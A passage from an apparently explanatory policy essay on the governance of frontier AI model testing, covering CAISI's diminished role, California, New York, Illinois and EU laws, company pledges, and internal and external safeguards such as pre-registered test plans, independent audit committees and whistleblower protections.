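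The order assigned the design of classified tests to three other agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it.

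CAISI meanwhile lost much of its public role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI resume publishing, according to his office's summary, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders.

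By November the institute still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how the institute's officials had also begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House could improve coordination, but an administration that wants American companies to lead the world in AI has its own reasons to avoid bad news about their models. European bank supervisors were similarly tempted to avoid bad news when they had no money to rescue a bank that failed a stress test.

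Secret testing might make developers more willing to cooperate, because a bad result would be less likely to embarrass them or help someone sue them. But outsiders then can't tell whether the government has tested a model rigorously, weakly or not at all. They also can't check whether a developer is exaggerating its model's abilities for commercial reasons, a concern raised by an expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*.

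More money would not fully solve the institute's problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the institute's duties, including managing the testing agreements, are not set out in law. An administration can therefore change or abandon them without asking Congress.

### What the laws require

The main laws differ in whether they make developers test their models or mostly make them publish their plans and results.

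| Law | Testing the developer must do | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | What its own published framework promises | The developer must disclose how far it used them |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California | No compulsory yearly audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
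| The EU's AI Act | State-of-the-art evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave | The European Commission can test the model itself |

California's law makes a developer describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, follow that description and publish a summary of the results before releasing a new model. The developer chooses the tests and can decide not to use outside testers, as long as it discloses this. Because the law makes a developer's promises binding, they are harder to drop quietly, but the developer also has a reason to promise less.

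OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much choice developers still have under the Californian and European rules. OpenAI may consider outside evaluations, among other evidence, when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the decision "reflects a holistic judgment". OpenAI also chose for itself how to handle harmful manipulation, such as running influence campaigns. It thinks, perhaps correctly, that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

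A developer that breaks the New York law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of their revenue. Delaying a flagship model could easily cost more. These penalties may be enough to make a company publish a document, but they are a weak reason to run a test that could stop a release.

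Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering yearly outside audits. Only Illinois ended up requiring them. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first in any state to do so. But an auditor might confirm that a company followed its framework without testing its models or examining whether the tests in the framework were any good. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

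The European law is the only one of the four that directly requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. According to The Next Web, since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test such models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing it access to a model, whereas American testers can only request access.

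A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can show they comply with the European law. It asks for independent evaluations as well as the developer's own. A signatory can go without the independent ones if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified testers and found none. The exception for a shortage of testers is reasonable while so few exist, but it means developers lose little if the shortage continues.

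### Bills and pledges

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announces OpenAI's support for two Californian bills that would regulate testers. SB 813 would let the state designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules for their independence. By 9 September 2026, both had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. Bills like these could increase the supply of credible testers, but a developer could still avoid an assessment unless another law required one.

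OpenAI has asked Congress to require independent assessments and wants it to set standards for testers' qualifications, security and access. Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), The Next Web reported that under the leaked draft, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Letting anyone act as an evaluator would ease the shortage of testers, but developers could then more easily find a lenient one.

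Federal policy currently depends on pledges. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary commitments that six companies signed at the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and form an internal team to monitor model safety. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and each company hires its own auditor.

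### Can a company be made to look harder from within?

Even with good outside testers, developers will do most of the testing. They can examine a model throughout its training and usually know best how to get good results from it. Several internal arrangements could make it harder for managers to avoid bad news, but the evidence for them comes from other industries.

A company could commit to a test plan before it sees any results, specifying how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, how long it can work and what score counts as dangerous. Managers who wanted an easier test would then have to change the plan openly. There is some encouraging evidence for this approach from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant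 benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but researchers had apparently been getting some of their positive results by choosing what to report.

A fixed plan can also miss an ability that nobody expected, so testers should be free to add tests. Anyone who wants to remove a test should have to give a written reason. There is no comparable before-and-after study of AI companies.

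Another option is to keep the test team separate from the people who sell the product. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency where a business-oriented team rated complex bundles of debt and an internal team monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This is good evidence that people in the same company can reach different conclusions when they have different incentives. But having a separate team was not enough, because the agency still issued the business-oriented team's ratings.

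Separation could make AI tests worse if it cut the testers off from the engineers who built the model, because testers need those engineers' help with elicitation. But the engineers' managers need not set the testers' pay or decide whether to keep their team. Without that separation, managers can cut the budget of the people checking their work, as the head of lending did to the auditors at the mortgage lender New Century. The White House pledge requires a safety-monitoring team but doesn't specify whom it should report to.

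Testers could also report directly to a committee of independent directors. American law already makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring and overseeing its financial auditor. April Klein found in 2002 that large American companies with mostly independent audit committees made smaller unexplained adjustments to their earnings. Honest companies may be more willing to appoint independent directors, so this is weak evidence that the committees caused the difference. A board committee for AI safety would be more useful if it received a list of the tests that staff proposed and managers rejected.

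### What whistleblowers can reveal

The evidence for whistleblowing is stronger. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the main financial regulator (7%). In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they exposed 41% of cases. Employees who exposed fraud had good reason to want a reward, since most of those named publicly said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change.

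An employee who reports a missing AI test may suspect a danger but have no evidence of it. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents when they report activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee whose manager has cancelled the only test for a danger might struggle to meet that standard. But the law also protects these staff if they report a violation of the law, which includes breaking the company's published framework. A framework that names particular tests would therefore protect such an employee much better than one that promises "appropriate" testing.

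The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for these reports and to pass information from it to their directors. Nobody has yet shown whether this leads AI companies to run more tests. Protection against dismissal may also not be enough for someone who expects to spend a whole career in a small industry.

### Capture, box-ticking, leaks and cost

The most obvious objection to outside testing is that developers will capture the testers. Testers who are assigned at random can't hope to be hired again as a reward for a favorable result, but they may still hope for a well-paid job at the developer. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives firms better incentives when there are only a few of them in the market, but they point out that the few large American audit and rating firms have not always been reliable without supervision. A regulator would need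 to keep checking the testers, and someone outside the government would need to be able to check the regulator.

Testers may also come to treat testing as a formality. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that a developer's own tests tend to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than find as many failures as possible. They want compulsory outside testing, as in aviation, drugs and financial auditing. Those examples show that such rules are practicable, but not how well they would work for AI. Williams and Scurrell also argue that teams made up mostly of technically trained adults overlook dangers to children and old people, which outside testers with the same training could easily miss too.

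Part of the answer may be to let the outside tester choose some of the tests and keep them secret until testing begins. A developer could then prepare for the standard tests but not the secret ones, much as banks cannot prepare fully for a stress test when they don't know the scenario. However, this would make results from different models harder to compare.

Leaks are far more dangerous in AI testing than in factory pollution testing, because the model itself could be stolen. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's computers, but then the developer may be able to watch what they do and prepare for it next time. A secure government facility would probably be better for the most dangerous work, provided the government published at least whether the model passed and how much time and access the testers had.

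Cost is a weaker objection where the rules cover only large companies. Even a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI.

Small developers would find the same audit much harder to afford, and OpenAI argues that the rules should cover only the few companies with the most capable models. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of what its model can do, and a small company might adapt a powerful model that someone else has released. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be ready to change the thresholds and what they measure. A cheap or free screening test could show which small developers need the full set of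 tests.
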